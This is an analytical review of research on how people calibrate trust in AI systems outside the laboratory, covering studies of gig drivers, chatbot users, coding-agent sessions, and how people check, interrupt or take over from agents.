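Almost all the evidence on trust calibration comes from tasks that researchers set. None of the 96 papers in the 2023 survey by Wischnewski and colleagues was a field study, which they attribute to the extra effort of fieldwork. Researchers have since followed gig drivers at work, surveyed chatbot users about errors they had encountered, and analysed hundreds of thousands of sessions with coding agents. These studies cover people using AI for their own purposes, but most do not measure how often the AI was right.

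### A schedule tool for gig drivers

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended which hours to work. It estimated their earnings for each hour from what drivers in the same city had earned the month before. In a trial that began in September 2023, the researchers asked drivers to use the tool on seven days within two weeks. Drivers saw the estimates in one of four formats. At the end of each day, they rated their trust on three five-point questions, compared their earnings with the estimate and said how much they intended to rely on the tool the next day.

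Drivers reported that their earnings roughly matched the estimate 49% of the time, beat it 23% of the time and fell short 28% of the time. When they felt they had earned at least as much as the estimate, they trusted the tool more and were more likely to keep relying on it. It is less clear whether trust itself predicted reliance. Its effect was not significant in the linear model the researchers used for their tests (p = 0.39), but a logistic model, which suits a yes-or-no outcome better, suggests a positive link.

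Drivers who saw daily totals, or ranges with cautious wording, reported the lowest trust but had reliance scores of about 0.59, compared with 0.32 for the basic format. The scoring may explain this as much as the formats do. Chen and colleagues counted drivers as no longer relying on the tool if they planned to use it less or didn't complete the next day's survey, so a driver who kept following the recommendations but got tired of the surveys and stopped answering would have counted as no longer relying on it. Only 33 drivers finished, and fewer dropped out in the two low-trust groups. The researchers acknowledge that drivers in the other groups may have left instead of reporting low trust, although those groups had also been more trusting on the first day.

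Drivers could also affect how accurate the estimates were. Three of the seven drivers interviewed used the estimates as earnings goals. A driver who works harder to reach $25 an hour makes an estimate of $25 look accurate.

### What chatbot users report

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. The questions, most of them open-ended, concerned ChatGPT and its hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Of the 187 who used such systems, 68% had noticed hallucinations and 14% weren't sure. About half (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% trusted the system slightly less and 31% much less. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One respondent trusted answers "100%" when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70 to 80% when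 the answer had to be correct.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust to the context. The survey can't establish this, because it did not measure how accurate the answers were. The participant who trusted answers less when more was at stake was sensibly responding to the consequences of an error, but the chatbot may have been equally reliable in both cases. People whose trust stayed the same may have expected errors all along or may have ignored a good reason to be careful. A few lost trust only after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, so taking part changed their attitude.

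People's reports of their own behaviour are also doubtful. In the same survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. But some of those who said they always verified the answers also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

Trust may also rise with use. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, came to see their chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they had. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of 115 people, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while people who reported understanding language models better trusted it less. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. In either case, higher trust could be better or worse calibrated.

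### What changes outside the laboratory

Often nobody knows which outputs were right. This limits behavioural measures most, because researchers can't tell which outputs a person should have accepted. It also limits correlative measures, which compare trust with a reliability figure. A relative measure requires only knowing which system is more reliable, so it can still work if other tests have shown that.

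If researchers estimate a chatbot's reliability from the errors that users notice, they can miss overtrust among users who rarely check its answers. Suppose two people each receive 100 answers from a chatbot, ten of them wrong. One checks every answer and finds all ten errors, while the other checks none and finds no errors. If each trusts the chatbot according to the errors they found, the first will expect 90% of its answers to be right and the second will expect 100%. Both will look well calibrated, although the second trusts it ten points too much.

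Reliability also varies from question to question. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of summaries and 60% of legal questions right. If someone asks for summaries 80% of the time and asks legal questions the rest of the time, its overall accuracy is 88%. If the proportions are reversed the next month, the figure drops to 67%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. A person who trusts it the right amount for each task might give the same general trust rating in both months and appear to have no trust sensitivity. Relative comparisons between people have the same problem if some ask harder questions. Measuring trust task by task avoids this, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with three tasks, each with a fixed level of accuracy.

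Because people choose which tasks to bring to an AI system, records of use lack many of the cases that behavioural measures need. Someone who expects bad legal advice from a chatbot won't ask for any, and the records won't show that decision, whether or not it was wise. Under-reliance is therefore largely missing from the records. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software on a user's instructions. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20%. If users had accepted more of the tool's work by the end, the change in tasks could have been the reason, rather than greater trust.

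Companies also update models while people are using them, so a trust rating from March and a record of behaviour from May could concern different systems. This is worst for correlative measures and trust sensitivity, because researchers need to know when reliability changed and by how much. An update could provide a natural relative test if researchers measured accuracy before and after it, but users' skills and tasks would probably have changed too. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that better models were not the only cause. It lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as other possible causes, but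 the data are not enough to separate them.

Finally, people who stop using a system disappear from the data, which can distort all three measures. The same study found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust accumulates, but the average could also rise because cautious users leave. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new users let it act without approval in 55% of their sessions and the other 700 in only 5%, for an average of 20%. If 600 of the cautious users leave, the average among those who remain is 42.5%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

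Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, show how much missing sessions could affect average success ratings. They collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and a language model rated the success of each from 0 to 100, with an average of 73. If 20% of all sessions had been abandoned unrecorded, and each counted as zero, the average would be 59. The people who give up are also unlikely to be typical. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while more experienced groups abandoned 5 to 7%.

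### When the user sees only the finished result

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The 2023 survey already covered delegation, but mainly in studies of automated vehicles. Most of the other systems in the survey were decision aids, whose advice people could accept or reject.

Accept-or-reject scoring does not suit agents. One instruction to Claude Code leads to about ten actions on average, and a user who accepts the result accepts all of them, including any they never saw. The user usually hasn't attempted the task alone first, so researchers have no initial answer from which to calculate relative self-reliance. The result may also be mostly right but contain one serious flaw. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot conversations may also have no single recommendation to accept or reject, because people rephrase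 questions, refine answers and combine parts of several replies.

A record of approvals also cannot show which results somebody reviewed and which they approved without review, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, that people had stopped reading them, or both.

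Giving participants the option to verify an AI's work helps researchers distinguish trust from reliance. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could reject the AI's help, verify its work or delegate to it completely. They chose to verify in 59% of 392 trials and to delegate completely in 12%. Trust and delegation were moderately correlated (0.52), but participants still rejected the help or verified the work in 79% of high-trust trials. Without the option to verify, a participant who trusted the AI but wanted to check its work would have appeared either less trusting or more reliant than they were.

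Delegating a task to an agent can be a mistake even when the result is correct. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 university students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. The students gave it plenty of freedom when it was only advising or the stakes were low, but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or that other people would see. When it acted without showing them a preview, they regretted delegating the task, even if they rated the output as successful. A behavioural measure based on correctness would count those decisions to delegate as good ones. For agents, ideal use also has to account for what the person was willing to authorise.

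### Checking, interrupting and taking over

Researchers could instead measure whether people check an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed automatic tests in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

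The table shows how far they got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. A count of checks would show extra checking in 92% of tasks, but participants fixed the defect in only 39%. Many checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but misread it.

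Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of 43 failures, and their average ratings were nearly as high after failures as after successes. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, these ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the task in which they fixed the defect.

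Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Dissanayake and colleagues treat time as a clearer sign of good oversight than confidence. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference probably overstates how much longer successful participants spent checking. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

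Scores also depend heavily on which defects the researchers choose. Participants fixed the easiest one in 75% of cases and the hardest in 8%. Their vigilance may also have been short-lived. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, the result of a single vigilance test would depend strongly on its timing.

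Interruptions are even harder to interpret. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often than new users did, which looks like more trust. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%, which looks like less. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. People interrupt for many reasons, though, so the total number of interruptions doesn't measure distrust. About 32% of interruptions provided missing information or corrections, 17% came because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

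Researchers can also measure how much of an agent's work people keep. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 65% of the agent's code survived when it wrote virtually all the code, compared with 56% when the user and agent shared the writing. They note that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny seems to be at least part of the reason, because the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the shared sessions. This isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of session may have involved different projects.

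*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to approve an agent's proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice incorrect proposals planted as a test. Software would block the planted proposals before they could do harm. The paper also proposes measuring how long people take to respond and to regain competent control when they have to take over from the agent.

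Planted errors are probably the best substitute for accept-or-reject scoring, because they let researchers test reviewers during ordinary work on cases where the right answer is known. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, regardless of how many genuine proposals they approve. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and frequent planted errors may make reviewers more watchful than usual. As with relative self-reliance, the catch rate means little unless researchers also count how much good work the reviewer rejects. Takeover times have a similar weakness, because a fast takeover isn't a sign of good judgment if the agent was doing well.

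### Decisions without a settled goal

Even with planted errors, somebody must know what a good result would be, and Benk and Sokol argue that for many decisions nobody does. They distinguish small-world problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are known, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or cannot be known. A small-world problem can still involve chance, with probabilities that are known, as in roulette, or can be discovered, as with the side effects of a new drug. In a large-world problem, further research would not reveal everything that might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to such problems.

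Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration suits small-world problems, but argue that in a large-world problem it reduces the whole decision to whether to follow the advice. They describe three levels of decision. At the lowest, people choose between options. Above that, people choose how to decide, for instance by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating. At the highest, people work out what their goals and options are. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, so a person can be perfectly calibrated about the advice and still be wrong to delegate, or be pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers rarely see this in experiments because they set the goal and the options in advance.

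The gig drivers' tool looked for the hours with the highest earnings, or for the fewest hours that would reach an earnings target. But in interviews before the trial, one driver said she was motivated more by contact with people. If a driver like her turned down a quiet, well-paid shift, a score based on earnings would count that as under-reliance.

Researchers could formalise the problem better by putting a value on company as well as on money, and a decision-theoretic benchmark such as the one by Guo and colleagues could then score the driver's choice correctly. Benk and Sokol answer that such a benchmark works only when the problem is already defined. People often discover what they want while they are deciding, and the AI's advice may change it. A driver might learn how much she values company only after a week of lonely shifts that the tool recommended, and it is unclear whether to score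 that week by her old or new preferences. Benk and Sokol also object to the rule that Hullman and colleagues propose for judging decisions, because it excludes the decisions they care about most.

Their answer is convincing for a decision as a whole but much less so for its parts. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs can't look up how much they should value free time. But they can check the chatbot's claims about salaries, notice periods and tax, and trusting a false one could ruin the decision. Researchers can measure calibration on those claims without grading the final choice. Benk and Sokol would rather judge how the decision was made, by asking whether the person's goals shaped it and whether they chose a suitable way of making it. They concede that this is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. They do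 not propose a way to score the process.
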